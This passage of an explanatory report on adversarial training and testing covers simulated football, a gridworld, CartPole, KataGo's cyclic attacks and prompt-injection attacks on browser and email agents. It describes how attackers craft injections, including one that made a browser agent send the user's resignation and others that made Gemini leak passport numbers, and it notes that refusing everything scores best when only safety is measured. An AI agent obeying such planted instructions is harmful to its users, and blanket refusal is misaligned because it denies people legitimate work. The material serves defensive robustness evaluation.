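They also prove that when only safety is scored, refusing everything is an optimal policy. Bullwinkel and colleagues include harmless requests to prevent this. In experiments with three open models, training attacker and victim together over several turns made the victims more robust, including against objectives left out of training.

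## Using information that only the defender has

A hidden goal is one example of information that a defender has during training but the released victim lacks. The delivery company can inspect its policy's weights, activations and estimates of future reward, and its simulator records the true position of every vehicle. The developer of a language model can also read the probability the model gave to each word, and the reasoning it wrote before acting, which users may never see.

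The defender cannot infer an attacker's goal from any of this information. But once the defender has chosen an objective, a training adversary that reads the victim's internals may find attacks sooner, and a victim that learns from the true state may get better feedback on its actions.

### The case for white-box adversaries

Casper and colleagues point out that white-box access usually belongs to a policy's developers, who can use it to find and fix flaws, although attack research often treats it as the worst case, in which an outsider has obtained the weights. A better white-box attack should therefore help developers more than it helps their opponents. The argument is weaker if the developers publish the weights, but they can still attack and retrain the policy before releasing them.

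They tested the idea in 2022 on a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, first against a scripted opponent and then against another trained agent. They then trained four kinds of adversary against these fixed victims. All four saw the pitch, and they differed in what else they saw:

- nothing else, which is the black-box case;
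- the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of future reward;
- the activations in the last layer of the victim's network;
- all of the above.

The two kinds of attacker that had access to activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box kind after 50 million, and they later reached higher scores. Access to only the action probabilities and the reward estimate also helped, but less.

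Casper and colleagues assume that the adversary's reward is roughly the negative of the victim's, so their experiment gives the adversary more access but leaves open the question of its objective. The assumption matters most for the reward estimate. In football, one side's prospects are roughly the reverse of the other's, so the victim's estimate gives the adversary a nearly complete estimate of its own reward. A shopkeeper's adversary would learn much less from the delivery vehicle's estimate, which falls by 5 both when the vehicle is about to take the detour and when there is a five-minute traffic jam ahead. The action probabilities would still show whether the vehicle is about to turn towards the shop.

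In a smaller experiment with a different kind of objective, the adversary altered the activations of GPT-2, an early language model, and earned reward when the model wrote toxic text. Adversaries that could read the activations learned faster, but the black-box adversaries caught up by the end of training.

For a defender, a faster attack is useful mainly if it produces a more robust victim. Casper and colleagues tested this on the running robot HalfCheetah by training it against adversaries that disturbed its actions. In one version, the adversaries also saw the robot's activations and chosen actions. Both versions made the robot cope better with changed friction and mass than ordinary training did, but there was no sign of a difference between them.

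The test used 64 combinations of friction and mass and no adversary, so it doesn't show whether the robots trained against informed adversaries would resist an attack better. The extra access helps an adversary find a policy's weak points, and the test's combinations weren't chosen to exploit those.

### Learning from the true state

A defender can also use private information when updating the victim itself. When an attacker falsifies a reading, the simulator still has the agent's true state. Venkatesh and colleagues study what an agent gains by learning from that true state when it will receive only the falsified one after release.

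Their simplest test is a five-by-five grid. Each step costs 1, a cell with gold pays 10, a cell with a bomb costs 10, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps at the latest. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it. The agent learns a table Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in cell s. One step of their method, PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), goes as follows:

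1. The agent is in cell s. The training adversary knows s and the whole table, and reports the cell that will lead the agent to the action with the lowest Q(s, a).
2. The agent works out which cells it could be in, given everything it has observed and done. It usually picks the action whose lowest value over those cells is highest, and sometimes a random one.
3. The simulator moves the agent to cell s′ and pays the reward R.
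4. The agent updates its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and both s and s′ are true cells. If Q(s, a) is 4, R is −1, the best value at s′ is 7, α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2.

At release, PB-GT discards the true state, the list of possible cells and the cautious rule in step 2. The agent looks up whatever cell its reading gives and takes the best action there.

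PB-GT is a variant of an earlier method by Sun and Zheng, which is cautious in the update as well. That method replaces the best value at s′ with the best value the agent can guarantee over all the cells near s′ that it might be in. If that value is 2, the new estimate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. At release, the earlier method discards only the true state and keeps the list and the cautious rule.

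Venkatesh and colleagues ran each learned table with each release rule to find out which part provides the robustness. The table below gives average rewards over 500 training runs. The worst case is the lowest result across 21 learned attackers and no attack.

| Learned table | Rule at release | No attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | trust the reading | 7 | −969 |
| PB-GT | trust the reading | 7 | −950 |
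| PB-GT | cautious | −732 | −848 |
| Sun and Zheng's method | trust the reading | −15 | −976 |
| Sun and Zheng's method | cautious | −687 | −744 |

PB-GT as designed was hardly more robust than ordinary Q-learning, even though it had trained under attack. This is because its update converges to the correct values for a world without an attacker, given a discount factor below 1 and enough visits to every state. The training adversary changes which cells the agent visits, but not the values it learns for them. The grid uses a discount factor of 1, so the convergence proof doesn't strictly cover it.

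An agent with correct values is still vulnerable, because the attacker only has to make it look up the wrong cell. A vehicle may have learned the right action for both 98 and 102 metres from a junction and still take the wrong one if its reading is off. ATLA's simulator also contains the true state, but its victim learns which action to take given the falsified reading, as it will have to after release.

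An experiment with CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, supports the same point without any adversarial training. The researchers added the cautious rule to ordinarily trained networks without changing the networks themselves. With the rule, these networks earned the maximum reward of 500 under both random noise and a random search for harmful readings. Without it, they averaged 291 and 300. PB-GT scored lower still, at 131 and 134, and its reward without an attack fell to 418.

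The cautious rule can make an agent perform worse or decide more slowly. On the grid, even an agent with unaltered readings had three or four possible cells left on average, and some of those could be next to the bomb. With Sun and Zheng's table, about 70% of unattacked episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that an error of one cell is too large for such a small map. On CartPole, the rule did not reduce clean reward, but each decision took about 34 times as long.

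The grid results also show how private information can inflate a reported score. Agents trained by Sun and Zheng's method earned a median of 7 when given the true cell and allowed to trust it, but a median of −788 when run as released, without an attack. A team that measured clean reward in the first way would report excellent results for a policy that nobody could deploy. Teams can avoid this error by scoring the exact program that will be released, with only the inputs it will have. On CartPole, the researchers also used the score under the release rule to choose which version of that method's network to keep.

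### Reasoning traces

Developers of language-model agents mostly give their private information to the attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. Like the later GPT-Red, this model can test drafts on the agent before it submits an attack. A simulator runs the agent on each draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.

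OpenAI doesn't show these reasoning traces to users and calls access to them an "asymmetric advantage" over outside attackers. In one attack found this way, an email instructs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

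The account gives no success rates, and it doesn't compare this attacker with one that learns only whether each draft worked, so we can't tell how much the traces helped.

The browser attacker needs the traces only while it searches, and this difference from the football experiment matters for training. The finished attack is an ordinary email that anyone could have written and sent, whereas the football adversary reads the victim's activations at every step of the match and cannot play the same way without them.

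An outsider may find the same injection as the defender, later or by another route. Wallace and colleagues report one such case. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the victim's private reasoning, so that the victim treats the planted instructions as its own reasoning. Other researchers discovered this attack independently. In tests where the attack came through the chat, GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6, which was trained with GPT-Red's attacks, resisted it 95.9% of the time.

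### Word probabilities

Google DeepMind has published a more detailed comparison of attackers with different access. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried to make Gemini leak private data, such as a passport number from earlier in a conversation. They used three automated attacks:

- Beam Search reads the probability that Gemini will make the call that leaks the data. It adds random fragments of text to an injection and keeps those that raise this probability.
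- Actor-Critic reads the same probability, but one language model writes the injections in ordinary language and another suggests improvements.
- TAP sees only Gemini's response, and measures how many edits would turn it into the call the attacker wants.

They used successful attacks from all three to generate thousands more, paired these with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the percentage of test conversations in which the best injection stole a passport number.

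| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |

TAP had the least information and did best in every column. A team that tested Gemini 2.5 only with Beam Search would have concluded that training had nearly solved the problem. The table shows that having probabilities doesn't guarantee a strong attack. It doesn't show that probabilities are useless, because the attacks also differ in how they search.

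### Attacks that only an insider could run

A training adversary with too much access may teach the victim to resist attacks that will never happen. The GPT-2 adversary, for example, changed the model's activations directly, but most possible changes to activations can't be produced by any text a user could type.

Resisting such attacks can reduce clean reward. Suppose an adversary that reads the delivery vehicle's activations learns to strike when two actions are almost tied. The vehicle might respond by driving slowly everywhere. It then earns 80 undisturbed and 72 under the best attack an outsider can manage. A vehicle trained against a black-box adversary earns 88 undisturbed and the same 72 under attack, so the extra caution lowers reward by 8 points on every undisturbed trip without improving it under an outsider's attack.

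There is little published evidence that this kind of training worsens ordinary performance. The HalfCheetah policy's reward without an adversary was about the same whether or not its training adversaries had access to its activations, and Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss on Gemini's other tasks. But these are two cases, and Gemini's attackers could only write text.

A defender can check for the problem by training a second adversary without the private information and giving it much more time. If it ends up doing as much damage as the informed one, an outsider with enough time could too, and the defence is worthwhile. In the football experiment, the black-box adversary needed ten times as many steps to match the informed adversaries' early scores, and it had not matched their final scores when training ended. The defender can also train one victim against each adversary, then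 compare the two victims' clean rewards and their rewards against new attackers that have only an outsider's access.

The defender should ask whether outsiders could work out the missing information before calling an attack impossible for them. Shi and colleagues note that attackers can often approximate a model's probabilities indirectly even when the developer doesn't reveal them.

The grid agent's list of possible cells is a clearer case. Sun and Zheng's cautious agent averaged −159 against attackers that could not see the list and −435 against attackers that could. The list exists only in the agent's memory, but an attacker that knows the method and the map can keep an identical one, because it chose every false reading and can watch every action. The −435 is therefore the fairer estimate.

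### Attacks that an insider misses

Inside information can also lead the training adversary away from attacks that work. For example, an adversary guided by the victim's reward estimate may neglect situations where the victim wrongly expects to do well.

Shi and colleagues suspect that something similar happened when they tested eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0 against three attacks each. In 8 of the 24 combinations, injections developed against the undefended model did better than injections developed against the defended one. They suggest that a defence can make the attacker's feedback noisy or uninformative while leaving the weakness in place.

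One proposed explanation for Gemini 2.5's results is that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to persuade in ordinary language, which partly offset the training. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same pattern one generation earlier. Gemini 2.0 resisted the Beam Search and Actor-Critic attacks better than Gemini 1.5 had, but its better grasp of language also gave the TAP attack more to exploit.

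Replaying attacks developed against an undefended model is an easy check. If they succeed more often than the informed adversary's attacks, the feedback that adversary receives is probably misleading. But a model that resists replayed attacks may still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. A collection of injections that succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, yet TAP reached 94.6% on the calendar task once it could adapt to the new model. The defender therefore also needs to test the finished model with an attacker that has only an outsider's access and can adapt to that model.

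For control policies, this attacker could use a method like the one in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The method adjusts its reward function during learning and searches for the moments when a bad action harms the victim most, without access to the victim's internals.

For language models, the outsiders should include people. Anthropic trains its Claude models on injections hidden in simulated web pages. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. GPT-Red has since broken far more scenarios than human contestants did, but Wallace and colleagues write that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

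Agents have also become much harder to attack. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time when they had 15 attempts.

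## Testing a robustness claim with attackers the policy has not met

A low attack success rate can mean that the policy is robust, or that the attackers in the test were weak or too similar to those it trained against. It is easier to tell which in Go, because the rules fix the attacker's objective, which is to win. If a Go program trained against attackers still loses to new ones, the reason cannot be that its developers guessed the attacker's objective wrong.

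### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the leading open-source program, searches ahead using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Its search per move is measured in visits, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

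Wang and colleagues gave their attacker grey-box access, which means it is not allowed to use KataGo's weights. Anyone can download those weights, but an attacker that copied KataGo would win half its games without exposing any weakness. They therefore started their adversary from random weights. An untrained network almost always loses to KataGo, so they trained it first against older versions, then against newer ones with more and more search.

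Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against premature passing and trained another adversary, which found the cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't recognise the danger until too late to save the ring. This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, although human amateurs can beat it. A human escapes the trap by capturing the small inner group first.

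### Three defences against a known objective

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences under the same threat model. KataGo's developer had already begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. The researchers then trained that adversary further against the defended program, and its win rate returned to 92%. This extra training used 8% as much computing as the defence, and the new attack was only a slight variant of the old one.

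The second defence alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved victim. Each victim quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against.

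They tested the final victim against one more adversary from this chain and against a new one that had never met the intermediate victims. The table shows some of the results for both defences. The last column gives the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier version it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| Defence | Test adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Computing |
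|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| The same | "gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | fine-tuned cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | last in the chain | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | new | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
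| Nine rounds | new | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

The new adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, which could beat undefended KataGo at a single visit but did not yet use the cyclic attack. The new adversary still developed its own cyclic attack. Its drop from 81% to 4% shows that the nine rounds did give some protection when KataGo searched further.

The "under 5%" figure also somewhat understates the attacker's compute relative to the defence, because the victim's total includes all of KataGo's ordinary training before the defence began. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), and the new adversary took 1,401, or about 21% of that.

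The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. A fine-tuned cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation.

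### Go programs since then

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer networks. Their hybrid lost 23.91% of games to the original cyclic adversary, while a purely convolutional network lost 70.44%. Every test game began from one of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, so the result shows only that it handles a known attack better. KataGo's first defence had passed a similar test before a fine-tuned adversary defeated it.

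In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the problem unsolved, because some rare combination of features can always turn up that the network misjudges. This is an expert's assessment, not a measured win rate against retrained attackers.

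*Ten Years after the AlphaGo Shock* (Kang, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. The match is little evidence of how robust KataGo is to adversaries, because Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (*Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Beats KataGo*, Yangcheng Evening News, 2026). Shin won the second game by simplifying the board early and protecting that lead.

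### Why the right objective was not enough

The objective rewards a training adversary for winning, but the adversary still has to find ways to win. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 study, KataGo's developer explains that there are many. Rings differ in size and in how much safe space they enclose, the group inside may be alive or dead, and there may be another ring within the ring. An adversary that finds one winning combination has little incentive to look for others. The victim then trains against that combination and learns too little about the rest.

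The nine rounds fit this explanation. All the adversaries in the chain used cyclic attacks that differed in ways a human would barely notice, but the victim's defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Finding new attacks was also slow, and training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the victims.

Some attacks did not involve rings. The gift adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids it. Training on more rings would not have covered this attack, although the attacker's objective was the same.

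*Position* (2025) describes a similar pattern across machine learning, where defences against specific attacks usually fail against other kinds. Tseng and colleagues, however, found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The delivery company's task is harder, because it would need such a collection for every objective it cares about.

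### The test procedure

A useful test checks separately whether the policy resists attackers who pursue a familiar objective in new ways and whether it resists attackers with new objectives. The delivery company could run such a test as follows.

1. **Freeze the victim.** The company saves the exact program it will release, including any filters, memory and search settings. If the team changes the program after seeing the results, it needs new test attackers, because the old ones have now influenced the design.

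2. **Train fresh adversaries on the objectives used in training.** Several should start from different random weights, since one may simply get stuck. In the Go experiment, three intermediate victims looked fairly robust against their own adversaries, but the last adversary in the chain beat all of them. If the defence assumed no objective, as with smoothing, the company can start with an adversary that minimises the vehicle's reward.

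3. **Train other adversaries on withheld objectives.** Before training begins, someone outside the training team lists possible objectives, such as detours past particular addresses, and sets some aside at random. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 did something similar with goals from a public competition. The same adversaries should also attack an undefended vehicle. If they cannot divert that one either, their failure against the defended vehicle proves nothing. A vehicle trained on the withheld objective can provide an upper bound for comparison.

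4. **Vary access and budget.** The company repeats the attacks with different levels of access, larger perturbation sets and more training, until further training stops helping. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins at a chosen rate. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this number, because someone may later find a cheaper attack.

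5. **Report clean reward beside attack reward.** A vehicle that never leaves the depot resists every detour. Robustness also had a price in Go: undefended KataGo beat the version trained for nine rounds in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The company should report each objective separately, along with how often the target behaviour happens without an attack.

Suppose these tests give the following attack success rates for two policies:

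| | Adversary from training | Fresh adversary, same objective | Fresh adversary, withheld objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 2% | 40% | 45% |
| Policy Y | 2% | 4% | 45% |

The two policies would score the same in a test against only the original training adversary. Policy X has the problem seen in Go, so its developers need to search more widely for attacks. Policy Y withstands new attacks on the familiar objective but fails when the objective changes. More rounds of the same training would probably not help Y much, and it needs different objectives or a method such as smoothing.

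For language-model agents, *AutoDojo* (2026) automates part of this procedure by searching again for successful prompt injections whenever the defence changes. The benchmark is meant to show what a realistic attacker can achieve, which one successful attack is enough to do, whereas a claim that a policy is robust requires many failed attacks as evidence.

### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent episode. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

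p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no successes in 50 episodes, the limit is 5.8%. A single success would raise it to 9.1%. (A two-sided 95% interval, which also allows for error in the other direction, would end at 7.1% for no successes.)

At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker with 15 independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same formula applies to objectives drawn at random from a large list. If the company tests four objectives and none of the attacks works, attacks could still work for up to 53% of the objectives on the list. Running thousands of episodes for each of the four would not change this, because the company would only learn more about the same four objectives.

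| Objectives tested, with no successful attack | Share that could still succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Suppose the company can run 200 test trips and calls an objective vulnerable if its attack works on at least half of all trips. It could run 50 trips for each of four objectives, but even if every attack failed, the upper limit on the share of vulnerable objectives would still be 53%. If it instead ran four trips for each of 50 objectives and every attack failed, the limit would be about 6.2%. This allows for the chance, at most one in 16, that four trips miss a vulnerable objective.

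The second plan requires 50 trained adversaries instead of four, and training them may cost far more than the test trips. The company can reduce this cost by training one adversary that takes the target address as an input, but it would then have to check that this adversary is about as strong as one trained for a single address.

Repeated episodes can also make other results look more certain than they are. Ju and colleagues played 30 games from each of their 24 positions, 720 in all, and reported their 23.91% result with a margin of about 3 percentage points. That margin was calculated as if all 720 games were independent. If games from the same position always ended the same way, there would be only 24 independent results, and the margin would be about 17 points. The true margin is probably between the two.

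These calculations depend on how the team chose the objectives. In the Meta-World experiments, each victim faced only the opposite of its own task, and no formula can turn that into an estimate for everything else a robot arm might do. A random draw from a list of addresses supports a conclusion about that list, but not about collisions or harms that nobody listed.

The limits also apply only to the adversaries in the test. Against a victim searching with 4,096 visits, Tseng and colleagues' new adversary won 4% of games and the last adversary in the chain won 59%. More games against the new adversary would have made the 4% estimate more precise without revealing the stronger attack.

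### Signs that the defence knew too much

A test can also mislead because the defender had information about the attacker that it would not have in practice. Papers rarely state this, but readers can often find it by comparing the descriptions of training and testing.

| What the test shares with training | How it shows in a paper | A more informative test |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's reward | The same formula appears in the training algorithm and the attack score, with no explanation of how a defender would know it | Withheld objectives |
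| The perturbation set | A single ε appears throughout | Attacks smaller and larger than the training value |
| Starting weights | The test attacker is "fine-tuned from" or "initialised with" the training adversary, often only in an appendix | Some attackers that start from random weights |
| The search method | The same named attack appears in the training loop and the results | An attack that searches differently |
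| The attacks themselves | The test replays a fixed set of prompts or positions, and gives no training budget for the attacker | Attackers trained against the finished victim |
| Choices made using the test | The team picks λ or the final version of the policy by its score under the test attack | Separate attacks for choosing and for testing |

A shared reward is legitimate if the defender has a real source for it, as in Go. Shared starting weights are harder to interpret because they can make the test attacker stronger. Most of Tseng and colleagues' test adversaries started from earlier cyclic ones. These adversaries won, so their head start does not weaken the conclusion that the defences failed. If they had lost, the result would have been little evidence about other kinds of attack. The adversary that learned the gift attack started from the early, non-cyclic version, which the researchers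 had chosen to encourage exploration.

A shared search method can hide failures even when the test attacker adapts to the finished victim. Paulus and colleagues tested their hardened Qwen model against the attacker they had trained alongside it, which succeeded 11.3% of the time. The gradient-based attack mentioned earlier succeeded 25.3% of the time. They report both numbers, but testing with only the first attacker would have missed more than half of the failures the gradient-based attack found.
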